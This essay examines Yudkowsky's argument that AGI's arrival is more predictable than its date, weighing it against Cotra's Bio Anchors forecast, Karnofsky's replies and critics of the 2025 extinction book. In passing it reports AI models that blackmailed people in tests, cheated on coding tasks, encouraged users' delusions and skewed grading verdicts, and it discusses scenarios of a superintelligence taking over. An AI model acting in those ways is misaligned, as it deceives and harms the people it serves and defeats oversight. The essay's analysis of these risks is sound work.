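# Yudkowsky's claim that the outcome of AI development is easier to predict than its timing or path

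## What the claim says and where it was made

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. He claims that the outcome of AI development is easier to predict than its date or the steps that lead to it. He thinks a person can be confident that somebody will eventually build machines that match and then exceed human intelligence, even with almost no idea who will build them, when, or with what design.

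Yudkowsky made the argument at length in December 2021, against a forecast from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funded much of the field of AI safety. The forecast was a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher there. Known as Bio Anchors, it estimates when advanced AI will arrive by comparing computers with brains and evolution. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, replied to Yudkowsky's attack. In the same months, Yudkowsky was arguing with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, about how gradually powerful AI would arrive.

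Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI able to do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Transformative AI, which Cotra's report tries to date, is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system, counted in operations. A median forecast is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, though the probability can be spread very widely around that year. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives the report's results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 (the median) and almost 80% by 2100, which leaves about a fifth of the probability for later or never.

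### The 1988 dialogue

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, wrote his case as a series of mostly invented conversations. The first takes place in 1988. A version of Yudkowsky with his 2021 opinions, but none of the knowledge he picked up in between, talks to the roboticist Hans Moravec about Moravec's new book, *Mind Children*. The Moravec character expects "strong AI", an older name for AGI, in about 2010, because supercomputers should by then match the brain's speed. (Christiano objected in the comments that this misreads the real Moravec, who expected a humanlike computer to cost $10 million before 2010 and $1,000 by 2030, and who seemed to place the large effects somewhere between those dates.)

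Yudkowsky's character starts from a general distrust of futurism, arguing that people are bad at predicting anything more than two or three years out. When Moravec answers that the Sun will rise in the east in 1992, Yudkowsky narrows the complaint to things that are new and unfamiliar. He concludes that we should not expect even a good futurist to have a generally good picture of the future. In his view, a great futurist picks out a few narrow facts that are exceptions because they can be predicted, and anyone who announces such an exception has a lot of justified scepticism to overcome.

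Yudkowsky offers "AGI eventually" as the exception. People keep working on the problem and making progress, if slowly, and the problem must have a solution because human brains already solve it. He grants that this doesn't make AGI a logical necessity, but calls it the way to bet. He doesn't think the date can be predicted in the same way. People predicted nuclear weapons, he says, but not nuclear weapons in 1945, and they predicted heavier-than-air flight, but not flight in 1903. Two years before each, some people thought it was fifty years away, and others had said decades too early that it was about to happen. He also considers it reasonable to worry that a serious pandemic will come some day and that a laboratory accident might cause it. He regards forecasting that it will start in November 2019 as different in kind, and adds later that nobody could have done so even in October 2019.

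The example of Japan helps keep the claim from being trivial, because it shows that leaving out the date is not enough to make a forecast safe. In 1988 many people expected Japan to dominate the world economy over the following decades. That forecast was about as coarse and undated as "AGI eventually", yet Yudkowsky's character says the outcome was not predictable. He doesn't explain the difference there, but his reasons for expecting AGI suggest one. Rivals can undo a country's lead, whereas later in the essay he calls knowledge of how to build AI a ratchet that usually turns only one way. The brain is also a working example of general intelligence, and nobody in 1988 could point to a similar example of Japanese dominance.

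Yudkowsky chose all these cases in 2021, knowing that aeroplanes and bombs had worked and that Japan's economy had stalled, so the list illustrates the claim more than it tests it. A test would also have to include technologies that people confidently expected "eventually" but that haven't arrived.

Yudkowsky had used some of the same history before, in more detail. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he recounted that Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before the two of them flew. MIRI's *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?* repeats the fifty-year figure, but the website of Yudkowsky's 2025 book gives it as a thousand years. In both versions, Wright was badly wrong about the timing of a machine he was about to build himself. The 2017 essay also gives the example of Enrico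 Fermi, who in 1939 was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction and who oversaw the first one three years later.

Fermi's mistake fits the claim poorly. He was wrong about whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible at all, which is supposed to be the easier question, and he was among the people best placed to judge it.

### Possible, eventual, when and how

Yudkowsky treats four questions differently, though he does not number them: whether something is possible, whether it will eventually happen, when it will happen, and by what path.

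Yudkowsky is most confident about what is possible. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* he "confidently" predicts that someone who really knew what they were doing could build a mind at least as powerful as a human one with fewer operations per second than the brain usefully performs. He refuses to soften this with "very probably". He argues that chips can run long chains of steps one after another, which neurons firing a couple of hundred times a second cannot, and that evolution's recent products are rarely efficient. Humbali, another character in the dialogue, calls him a hypocrite for preaching humility about the future and then being certain of something. Yudkowsky answers that experience teaches a person which guesses tend to fail badly and which don't. That may be true of him, but an outsider has little to check, and he admits that he does not know how to teach the skill.

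The prediction that AGI will eventually be built assumes that AGI is possible and that people will keep trying to build it. MIRI wants governments to prevent the construction of smarter-than-human AI, so Yudkowsky's prediction must be read as conditional on nobody stopping that work, even where he doesn't state the condition.

Yudkowsky says that people almost never predict the timing of a new development correctly until it is two years away, and often not even then. He does have leanings, though. In the same essay he says he has never tried to settle on a median year and thinks naming years is harmful, but concedes that his behaviour seems to reveal a median "well before 2050". Astral Codex Ten notes that he also gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, not altogether seriously. His early public predictions were wrong. In 1999, aged nineteen, he wrote that the most realistic estimate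 for an AI "transcendence" was 2020, and he owned a T-shirt spray-painted "Singularity 2005". A MIRI page written after October 2024 calls the timing uncertain but gives a rough range. Its researchers would not be surprised if it took two or five years, but would be surprised if it took more than twenty. The claim is best read as a comparison, since Yudkowsky has opinions about the date but trusts them much less than his opinions about the outcome.

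Yudkowsky tells the Open Philanthropy character that if AGI arrives in 2040, its makers will have used a method that Open Philanthropy does not know how to use. If it arrives in 2025, some researchers may already know the method. He draws a parallel with 2006, when almost nobody could have named gradient descent, which trains a neural network by making small adjustments to its internal numbers to reduce its errors, as the method that would take over. He says he could see at the time that someone would find a method needing less computation than re-running evolution on a computer. So it is predictable that AI methods will come to need less computation, even when the technique is not.

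According to MIRI's page, which makes a slightly different distinction, scientists and engineers have been far better at predicting whether a technology is feasible *and what it will be like* than at predicting when it will arrive. In 2021, Yudkowsky made a more modest claim about AGI, that he could predict it without knowing its design, maker or method.

Yudkowsky states most of this distinction in one sentence near the middle of *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. Writing about the next big change of method in AI, he says he is far less able to speak confidently about its timing than about the "existence and eventuality" of such methods.

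### The labels "easy call" and "hard call"

Neither label occurs in the 2021 essay, but the word "call" does. Yudkowsky writes that nuclear weapons and flight "were called", that almost nobody "could have called" the jump to gradient descent, and that it remains to be seen whether the novelist Vernor Vinge, who in 1993 expected superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030, made "a good call". The essay belongs to the 2021 MIRI Conversations, a collection made up mostly of written discussions between Yudkowsky and others, including Christiano and Cotra. It was included as a partial follow-up to those discussions. Yudkowsky agreed that it fitted, but said he was prompted more by meeting somebody who thought him arrogant for not moving his own estimate towards Open Philanthropy's.

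The terms "hard calls" and "easy calls" come from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published in September 2025. *Resources for Introduction* confirms that the book's introduction is titled "Hard Calls and Easy Calls". The introduction explains the idea with a losing lottery ticket and a melting ice cube. On the book's website, *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* counts the date as a hard call and gives a historical example. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard, who had been the first person to predict nuclear chain reactions correctly, wrote a letter warning the United States about nuclear weapons, but he could not have told the government that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years.

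The 2025 label covers much more than the 2021 exception did. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, searched the book for the phrase "easy call" and listed the results. Some are close to "AGI eventually": artificial minds will exceed human minds, and if something looks possible under the laws of physics, somebody will eventually do it. Others are about what follows, namely that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, would not dutifully serve its makers, and would leave no survivors. In the book, exactly how an AI would fight is a hard call. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) presents loss of control over superhuman AI as the argument's one easy call.

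Quirk accepts that artificial minds will greatly exceed human ones and that a superintelligence could win. He is less persuaded that it would choose to, or that it would fail to serve its creators. It seems fair to separate these claims, because the three reasons Yudkowsky gave for "AGI eventually" (continued effort, progress, and the human brain as a working example) don't bear on what an AGI would want. The later claims therefore need their own argument. The book also concedes that an easy call can be wrong. Its example is Vesna Vulović, a flight attendant who survived a 1972 plane crash when her death would have been an easy call.

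### Two years' warning

Late in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, in the dialogue set in 2020, Yudkowsky turns the claim into advice. He says that people who don't think they have a "Thielian secret" about timing should adopt a general policy of expecting at most two years of warning, and less if they are not watching the signs closely. The phrase alludes to the investor Peter Thiel and means a truth that a handful of leading researchers know years before everyone else.

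This advice asks that a plan still work if the first clear evidence of AGI comes two years before AGI itself, and it is compatible with AGI being thirty years away. Yudkowsky doesn't derive the two-year figure. It matches the Wright anecdote and his remark that big inventions look fifty years off two years before the headlines, so it is probably safest to treat it as a rule of thumb from a few famous cases. He also doesn't spell out in the essay what such a policy would contain. MIRI later argued that if governments mean to prevent smarter-than-human AI, they will have to act before it is clear how much time remains. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website warns against assuming that an unknown date is a distant one. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus moved their estimate for the first general AI from 2049 to 2037 in one year, between 2021 and 2022.

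Daniel Kokotajlo, who now directs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, raised the main practical objection in the essay's comments. He agreed that society should be able to react to something like two years of warning and that Cotra's dates were too late. But he thought a probability distribution over possible dates was still important for decisions, such as advising people on whether to go to graduate school and choosing what research to take on.

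If a doctorate takes five years, somebody who gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in that time can reasonably enrol, while somebody who gives it 60% should probably look for work that brings benefits sooner. Assuming they will get at most two years' notice doesn't help either of them decide. Any choice whose benefits come later than the warning period requires some estimate of how likely AGI is to arrive in the years beyond that period.

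Yudkowsky had already partly conceded this. He says in the dialogue that a person's plans inevitably reveal implicit probabilities for different years, and that a wise forecaster treats those probabilities as intuitive and doesn't expect them to be very good. Adam Shimi, replying to Kokotajlo under *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, thought Yudkowsky would accept the value of a distribution, and quoted a 2008 essay in which Yudkowsky claimed he could say that things should speed up at some point, but not by how much. Shimi thought the disagreement was about where the numbers come from. Kokotajlo wanted to keep Cotra's framework but use his own estimates of the required compute. Shimi answered that Yudkowsky thought nobody could know the required compute until AGI was nearly built.

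## How an outcome could be predictable when its date is not

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky argues that forecasts usually fail because the thing people want to know tends to depend on several facts at once, and not knowing even one of them can make the forecast wrong. An outcome is predictable only if it comes about whatever those unknown facts turn out to be. He thinks AGI is such an outcome, and he argues for this with two lines on a graph.

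### Two lines that cross

Yudkowsky treats the timing of AGI as the product of three factors:

- the compute available in each year, which people can measure and which has grown steadily;
- how much researchers know about cognition and algorithms, which also grows but is much harder to measure;
- the compute that building AGI would take at any given level of knowledge, about which he says we know almost nothing.

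The amount of compute needed to build AGI falls over time as people learn more, while the amount available rises. Yudkowsky says that available compute will reach the amount needed at some point, which is why he can predict AGI. He can't predict the date because nobody knows how to work out the amount needed in each year. In his view, Moravec carefully measured chips and retinas because those were the things he could measure, even though the date couldn't be worked out from them.

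Some invented numbers make this easier to see. Let A be the compute available today, doubling every d years, and let R be the compute that AGI would require today, halving every h years. Then:

years to crossing = log2(R/A) / (1/d + 1/h)

This formula and the figures below are only an illustration, and nobody has offered them as estimates.

| Required compute over available compute | Slow change (d = 2, h = 2.5) | Fast change (d = 0.5, h = 2/3) |
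|---|---|---|
| 10^3 | about 11 years | about 3 years |
| 10^6 | about 22 years | about 6 years |
| 10^12 | about 44 years | about 11 years |

With slow change, someone who doesn't know whether the gap is a thousandfold or a trillionfold can't tell whether it will take 11 years or 44 to close. But the lines cross in every row, so that person can still predict the crossing. The wait grows with the logarithm of the gap, so the trillionfold gap takes only four times as long to close as the thousandfold one, though it is a billion times larger. The lines also cross if only one of them moves. Better methods alone would close a millionfold gap in about 50 years, and better chips alone would close it in about 40.

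Fast change narrows the range of dates between the top and bottom rows from 33 years to under nine. Moravec makes this point in the dialogue when he replies that his estimate of the brain's computing power is unlikely to be wrong by three orders of magnitude, and that even an error that large would amount to only ten years of Moore's Law (he assumes that compute doubles about once a year). He offers to widen his forecast from 2010 to 2000–2020.

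The arithmetic supports Moravec in that the date could be predicted in principle. How precisely depends on how fast the lines move and how well we know R. Yudkowsky answers that Moravec doesn't know R to within three orders of magnitude, because we can infer very little from the brain about what an artificial design would need. Humbali proposes a much wider range, from ten million to ten quintillion operations per second, a trillionfold range that covers 44 years at the slow rates. Yudkowsky replies that a range that wide is more likely to contain the answer by coincidence.

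The formula also makes the arrival of AGI look easier to date than it is, because it assumes that both rates are known and constant. With a millionfold gap and d = 2, changing h from one year to five moves the crossing from about 13 years away to about 28.

Yudkowsky makes the same point half-jokingly with his "Moore's Law of Mad Science", under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the Earth drops by one point every 18 months. Even if we knew this was exactly true, he says, we couldn't work out when the Earth would be destroyed, because we don't know the current minimum. It would take 90 years to fall to 100 from 160, but only 15 from 110. But we would still know that we had a serious and worsening problem.

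The 2025 book's website applies this to modern AI. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?* says that extending a steady trend line by a year or two often works, but that nobody knows which height on the line matters. Researchers can project a model's "perplexity", a measure of how well it predicts text, but they can't say in advance what perplexity corresponds to a given level of chess skill, let alone to the ability to kill everyone.

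### What the crossing takes for granted

Lines that approach each other don't have to meet. The prediction that these ones will rests on four premises:

- The compute needed for AGI is finite and low enough for real machines to reach.
- The pressures continue, so people keep buying compute and looking for better methods.
- Many routes lead to AGI, so the failure of one company or technique only causes a delay.
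- Nothing stops the process, such as a ban, a war or some other catastrophe.

The human brain is good evidence that the requirement is finite. As for the pressures, Kraus (2025) reports in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that Yudkowsky and Soares point to company executives who openly plan to build superintelligence (AI that outdoes humans at almost every mental task) and stand to profit from it. They also point to the prospect of AI systems speeding up AI research.

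The weakest premise is that nothing stops the process, and Yudkowsky and Soares are trying to make it false. How likely it is to hold also depends on the date. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that something halts AI development for good. If the crossing is 11 years away, the chance that development stops first is about 10%. If it is 44 years away, the chance is about 36%. So someone who has no idea of the date can be nearly certain of the outcome only if they also think a permanent halt is very unlikely.

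### A confident endpoint that failed

The biologist Paul Ehrlich made a similar forecast. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), he wrote that the battle to feed humanity was over and that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s despite any emergency programmes. He did give a decade, but his confidence came from where he thought the trends would lead. Population was growing by about 2% a year and he didn't believe food production could keep up, so he concluded that demand for food would exceed supply.

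Famines in the 1970s killed perhaps a few million people. World population has more than doubled since 1968 without the mass starvation that Ehrlich expected. His premise that the pressures would continue was wrong. Farmers planted new high-yield varieties of wheat and rice, which quickly raised harvests in India and elsewhere. Couples also began having fewer children, so population growth slowed from about the time the book came out.

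Ehrlich's mistake counts against "AGI eventually" less than it might seem. Almost everybody involved was trying to prevent famine, and they had reason to try harder as it looked closer. With AGI, much of the effort goes toward building it, because signs that it is close attract money and researchers. That could change if the same signs frightened governments into stopping its development.

His mistake is more worrying for the prediction that superintelligence would kill everyone, since nearly everyone would want to prevent that. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) lists Malthus's population disaster and the Y2K bug among catastrophes that didn't happen, and adds that Yudkowsky once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". It also points out that someone who repeatedly predicts doom can still be right.

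Yudkowsky and Soares reply on their website, in *Aren't people always panicking and overreacting to things?*, that people often do overreact, but that some dangers never materialised because people acted. Countries banned the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the layer recovered. The Cold War never became a nuclear war. They conclude that one has to look at the details of each case.

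That seems right, but it makes it harder to argue that the outcome is easy to predict. With both the ozone layer and the Cold War, a forecaster who understood the danger perfectly could still have got the outcome wrong by underestimating the response. Quirk makes much the same point about the people who expected nuclear war to destroy everything. He thinks they were right about the danger but wrong about humanity's ability to decide not to die.

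### Ice cubes and lottery tickets

In the introduction to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as Quirk quotes it, Yudkowsky and Soares give two examples of easy calls, cases in which "we know where almost all paths lead". Nobody knows which numbers will come up in tomorrow's lottery, but your ticket will almost certainly lose. An ice cube dropped into a glass of hot water will melt, even though nobody can track the water's molecules.

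They also write that all the uncertainty "adds up to" a strong prediction, but that is true only when something else is known, such as the relevant physics or the odds. Melting a 20-gram ice cube takes about 6,700 joules, and 200 grams of hot water gives up that much heat by cooling about eight degrees Celsius. Anyone who knows this can predict that the ice will melt without tracking individual molecules. Powerball, an American lottery, has about 292 million equally likely combinations, so any one ticket will almost certainly not win the jackpot.

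Without that knowledge, you can predict very little from uncertainty. If somebody hands you a ticket for a draw you have never heard of, there might be millions of other tickets or there might be two. You know even less about this draw than about Powerball, and you should be much less confident that you will lose.

The prediction that AGI will eventually arrive is supported by a plausible mechanism, the brain as a working example, and the many people trying to build it. These make it a good bet, but not as safe as predicting that ice will melt in hot water, because it has no equation or list of equally likely outcomes behind it. Quirk similarly objects that the physics analogy suggests a "natural law" level of confidence, which most people would struggle to have in much more ordinary predictions.

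### Whether extinction is an easy call

Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction of extinction is conditional. As Kraus quotes them, everyone dies if anybody builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques". They don't claim to know how it would happen. Their book tells a long story about an AI called Sable that takes over the world, but *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, says that the story isn't a prediction and that the future could go many other ways. They claim that nearly all of those ways end with everyone dead.

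Their main reason concerns an AI's goals. Engineers train an AI until it behaves well rather than writing its motives, so it ends up with whatever motives happened to produce that behaviour in training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which favoured people who survived and had children but produced people who crave ice cream. They expect a superintelligence to have similarly odd goals, and think few of the goals it might acquire would leave room for humans. In *More Was Possible*, Collier quotes the book's comparison that an AI with strange purposes wouldn't happen to fill the future with flourishing people, any more than we happen to build houses with a prime number of stones.

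This argument has the same form as the lottery argument, with a good future in place of the winning ticket. It works if training produces more or less random goals from a huge range, but not if training reliably favours a small part of that range.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that training shapes a network more directly than evolution shaped the brain. Evolution could only adjust genes, which hold very little of what a brain learns in a lifetime, whereas gradient descent adjusts every number in the network. They think training is closer to how a person learns. A child brought up where everyone considers lending at interest immoral will very probably come to think so too. All three founded Mechanize, an AI company, so they have a stake in the answer.

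They also object to counting goals at all. If a colleague brings homemade cookies to the office, nobody concludes that the cookies are probably poisoned just because most of the possible motives might not be generous. Barnett and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that if the theory were right, they would expect people to have caught AI systems plotting to kill everyone, but that this had rarely if ever happened.

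Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a company keeps training its chatbot until it says friendly things, so what it says is poor evidence about its motives. They also list cases that they think reveal alien drives, including models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks and encouraged users' delusions. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of these are recognisably human failings.

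The point about friendly chatbots is good, but it only removes a reason for confidence that AI will be safe. It doesn't show that an AI's underlying motives are hostile or indifferent to us, and an easy call needs evidence closer to that. Human failings wouldn't be very comforting either, since a superintelligence that blackmails people could be a disaster without being at all alien.

An earlier step in the argument is that a superintelligence would have goals. Yudkowsky and Soares say that training a machine to succeed also trains it to want things, in the sense that the chess program Stockfish behaves as if it wants to win. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* objected that the book never establishes this. When the newsletter reposted the review, it added an Anthropic finding that counts against this objection. Models grading transcripts gave positive verdicts about 74% of the time when told that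 a negative verdict would get the transcript's author punished, but only 3% of the time when told that a positive verdict would. This looks like a preference, apparently for protecting the author.

The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* counts five premises in the book's case. It says the book argues at length for three: that a superintelligence could destroy humanity, that it would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect, and that all existing plans to prevent this are doomed. The other two are implicit, and the book barely argues for them. One is that nobody can soon build superintelligence without giving it long-term goals of its own.

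Extreme confidence is hard to reach when an argument depends on five premises. Someone who gives each premise a 90% chance, assuming the ones before it hold, should give the conclusion about 59%. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky told the journalist Kevin Roose that he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Five equally likely premises would each need a probability of about 99.9% to produce that figure.

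Collier thinks doom is nearly certain only if AI takes a particular path, a fast takeoff in which it goes abruptly from below human ability to far above it. She says the book hardly argues that this will happen. If AI improves gradually, people can study weaker systems, make mistakes and correct them. Barnett and colleagues make a similar case using the example of Microsoft, which is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but nowhere near able to conquer the world. They expect AI systems to spend time in that middle range too.

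If Collier is right, extinction isn't an easy call by the book's own standard, because it depends on which path AI takes. Yudkowsky told her that he doesn't think his arguments need a fast takeoff. The website defends this by comparing AI to dragons that people are trying to enslave, which will roast their masters once fully grown, whether they grow up quickly or slowly. Kraus gives another of the website's replies, that any AI weak enough to test safely operates under different conditions from one that could kill everyone, so methods that work on the first may fail on the second, just as a spacecraft that passed its tests on Earth may fail near Mars.

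The spacecraft comparison is better than the dragon one, which depends on nobody learning anything useful while the dragons are growing. It identifies a real risk, since at some point people have to rely on a method in conditions where they haven't been able to test it. But engineers do sometimes get spacecraft to Mars, so the comparison supports the claim that this could easily fail, not that it will. Kraus also doubts that the break between the two kinds of AI would be so sharp, and he notes that job losses, scams or attacks involving AI might alarm the public well before superintelligence arrives. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks", a claim Kraus thinks would take another book to establish.

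Bayesian Investor's *Book review* recommends reading the book with Clarke's First Law in mind. This is the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's rule that a distinguished elderly scientist is almost certainly right to call something possible, and very probably wrong to call it impossible. Predicting that AGI will eventually arrive means claiming that it is possible and that people will keep trying until they build it. The extinction claim depends partly on it being impossible to make superintelligence safe with anything like current methods. People will keep trying to do that too, so the continued effort that makes AGI likely is also a reason to doubt the extinction claim.

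None of this makes extinction unlikely, and Kraus thinks even a small chance of it is arguably too high. Quirk says people shouldn't build superintelligence whether the chance is 10%, 50% or 90%. He finds one line in the book persuasive, that it is "not an easy call that everything is going to be fine", but this is a much weaker claim than the book's title.

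## The argument against dating AI from biology, and the replies

*Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020) attempts the kind of forecast that Yudkowsky thinks nobody can make. Cotra estimated when some project could afford to train a "transformative model" by brute force, and used the answer as a guide to when transformative AI would arrive by any method. Training a model, which sets its internal numbers (its parameters), takes far more compute than running it. Cotra warned that her conclusions didn't yet reflect Open Philanthropy's institutional view and asked people not to post the key graphs on social media.

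### How Bio Anchors reaches a date

Cotra began with a colleague's estimate that the brain performs between 10^13 and 10^17 operations a second. The middle figure, 10^15, is based on about 10^15 synapses (connections between neurons), each passing on roughly one signal a second. She guessed that an artificial network would need ten times that figure, since evolved systems tend to be more efficient than engineered ones. She then used six methods, which she called anchors, to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a network.

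The lifetime anchor is the amount of computation a brain does in its first 32 years, or about a billion seconds. The total is only 10^24 operations, barely more than OpenAI had used to train its language model GPT-3. Cotra thought this estimate was far too low and raised it.

Three anchors use measured trends in machine learning to estimate how much training a neural network as powerful as a brain would need. They differ in the "horizon", which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. This might take seconds for a model learning to write sentences and years for one learning to run a company.

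The genome anchor assumes a network with as many parameters as human DNA has bytes, about 750 million, and a horizon of years. The evolution anchor adds up the computation of every nervous system since the first neurons, assuming that the average animal's did as much computation as a nematode worm's.

Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* gives the medians below, and the weights are the ones in Astral Codex Ten's account. (Epoch AI has 15% and 20% for the short and long horizons.)

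| Anchor | Operations needed to train, using 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon (up to about 17 minutes) | 10^32 | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon (up to about 12 days) | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon (up to about 32 years) | 10^37 | 15% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra kept the last 10% for the possibility that all six figures are too low.

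In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 operations, so a training run of 10^33 operations would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. Cotra assumed that the price of compute would halve about every two and a half years and that better algorithms would halve the amount of compute required every two to three years. She expected the largest training budget to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

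On those assumptions, the 10^33 run becomes affordable around 2040, when it costs about $150 billion and the budget has grown to about $180 billion. A run a hundred times larger becomes affordable about seven years later. Cotra combined all the anchors, with a wide range of error around each, and got a median of 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, tested this result by changing the weights, cutting the maximum budget to a tenth, slowing the fall in prices and speeding up algorithmic progress. The median only moved to about 2065. But some of his changes made the date earlier and others made it later, so the test didn't show how much any single number mattered.

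### Twenty watts

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky argues that comparing the computation done by brains and computers is no better a way to date AGI than comparing their power consumption. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. We know enough about how brains and chips use energy to see that this comparison is useless. He thinks we would see the same about computation if we knew as much about how brains and future AIs use it.

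Karnofsky (2021), in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, says he would be interested in a forecast based on power consumption if AI improved systematically as it used more power. Machines would also have to show insect-like abilities at around an insect's power consumption, and start succeeding at vision and speech as they came within a few orders of magnitude of a brain's. Finally, there would have to be no better measure, but he thinks compute is one, and that extra power would be useful mainly because it would allow more of it.

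Karnofsky's reply seems right about the trend in how networks improve with compute. Researchers had measured it, so Cotra wasn't relying on the brain alone. But she did rely on the brain to say how much compute is enough, and the evidence for that is much weaker. She thought that DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft used about as much compute as a honeybee and seemed about as impressive. Alexander asked what the program was supposed to be impressive at, since it and a honeybee do such different things.

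### Bounding and pinpointing

Yudkowsky also expects somebody to find a new method that makes Cotra's figures irrelevant. He reasons that thirty years is long enough for large changes in a heavily researched field, and that researchers are always looking for methods that need less compute. Even a modest change within deep learning, he says, could invalidate the calculation. His example is mixture-of-experts, a technique for training a network in specialised pieces. He didn't expect it to succeed, but many leading models now use it.

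Karnofsky answers that Cotra had allowed for this. He quotes her argument that by the time anyone can afford the brute-force method, somebody will plausibly have built transformative AI by "that route or any cheaper route". A better method would only bring transformative AI sooner, so the forecast is a soft upper bound, meaning that the AI will probably arrive before the forecast date. But Cotra also thought that a lack of data, the need for testing, or regulation could cause delays that her model left out. She therefore treated the model's output as a rough central estimate, probably too optimistic about 2025 and too pessimistic about 2075.

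Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, grants that transformative AI almost certainly won't be built in the way the Bio Anchors model assumes. Unlike a climate model, which tries to include every major influence on temperature, Bio Anchors leaves out things that will obviously matter. He uses it to decide which probabilities would be hard to defend. His own probabilities for transformative AI are at least 10% by 2036, 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100, and he would struggle to understand anyone who put the 2060 figure below 25% or above 75%.

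This answers the charge that Cotra ignored new methods, but it weakens the median. If 2052 is an upper bound on one route, using it as a central estimate requires judging that the omitted delays and shortcuts roughly cancel out. Cotra admitted that she weighed many considerations together in her head, so the median was partly intuitive.

The bound also assumes that the brute-force method would work. Yudkowsky calls this assumption "not only tentative but probably false", while Karnofsky calls a slightly modified version "tentative and probably true".

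Yudkowsky's Open Philanthropy character replies that if brute force might fail, AGI could take longer than Cotra's report suggests, so Yudkowsky can't call the estimate uninformative and also say that it is predictably too late. Yudkowsky concedes that there is "some justice to that" and separates the two claims. He thinks the biological estimate provides very little information about the date, but his own view of AI makes him think that Cotra's dates are too late.

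Yudkowsky offers an argument for the second claim to readers who insist on using biology. As researchers learn more, the compute they need should fall from the amount evolution used towards the amount needed to run one brain, and gradient descent had already reduced it by ten orders of magnitude. He admits that from his perspective this is "nothing but a clever argument". So his case for an earlier date rests mostly on a view of AI that he doesn't spell out, and Karnofsky complains that he never argues for expecting a different method so soon.

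### Old methods with more compute

If better algorithms halve the compute requirement every two to three years, older methods should be able to match newer ones with modestly more compute. Yudkowsky calculates that researchers using only techniques from before 2017 should then have been able to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with about twice its compute. They should also have been able to build a professional-level Go program with 2006 techniques and 8 to 16 times the compute of DeepMind's AlphaGo.

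He finds this implausible because in 2006 researchers had no standard way to turn much more compute into much better results. Deeper neural networks didn't work. The winning entry in a 2007 round of the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 models because its makers couldn't get the same benefit from one large model.

Cotra replied in the comments that she meant something else by "year Y compute requirements". If a good team, about as large as AlphaGo's, started work on a task in year Y with as much money as it wanted and two to five years to finish, the requirement is the compute it would buy under its cheapest workable plan. The team could invent new methods along the way, so the definition doesn't assume that old code would have worked on bigger computers. By this definition, Cotra thought a team could have matched GPT a couple of years earlier with somewhat more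 compute, and AlphaGo several years earlier with significantly more. She wasn't sure of the ratios, and called the definition convoluted but the best she could do after about ten hours of thought.

The definition resolves the objection but makes the number almost impossible to measure, because nobody can go back to 2006 and give a team unlimited money.

Christiano's figures for chess, also in the comments, help explain the disagreement. With modern algorithms, a team could have won the 1995 computer championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's compute, while modern hardware would have cut the cost more than a thousandfold, so hardware seems to have mattered more. But software looks far more important for reaching the 2015 level of play, because the old programs basically can't be scaled up that far. A steady halving time therefore describes tasks the old methods could already do. It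 is much less reliable for tasks they couldn't do, which in 2020 included everything that would make an AI transformative.

### Always thirty years away

Cotra's 2020 report had a median forecast of 2050, and Yudkowsky finds that date suspicious. The writer Charles Platt had observed that people always predict strong AI thirty years from when they make the forecast. Yudkowsky suggests that some of the model's inputs, such as the time better algorithms take to halve the computation needed, were known so loosely that the model could have produced any date that sounded reasonable.

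Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, drew Platt's line through a collection of past forecasts and thought it fitted well enough for a half-joking law. Karnofsky doubted this and guessed that a proper trend line would put a 2020 forecast more than 30 years away. Barnett ran the regression and agreed. When Barnett excluded predictions later than 2100, a cut-off he called arbitrary, the law fitted better and the median forecast was 25 years away.

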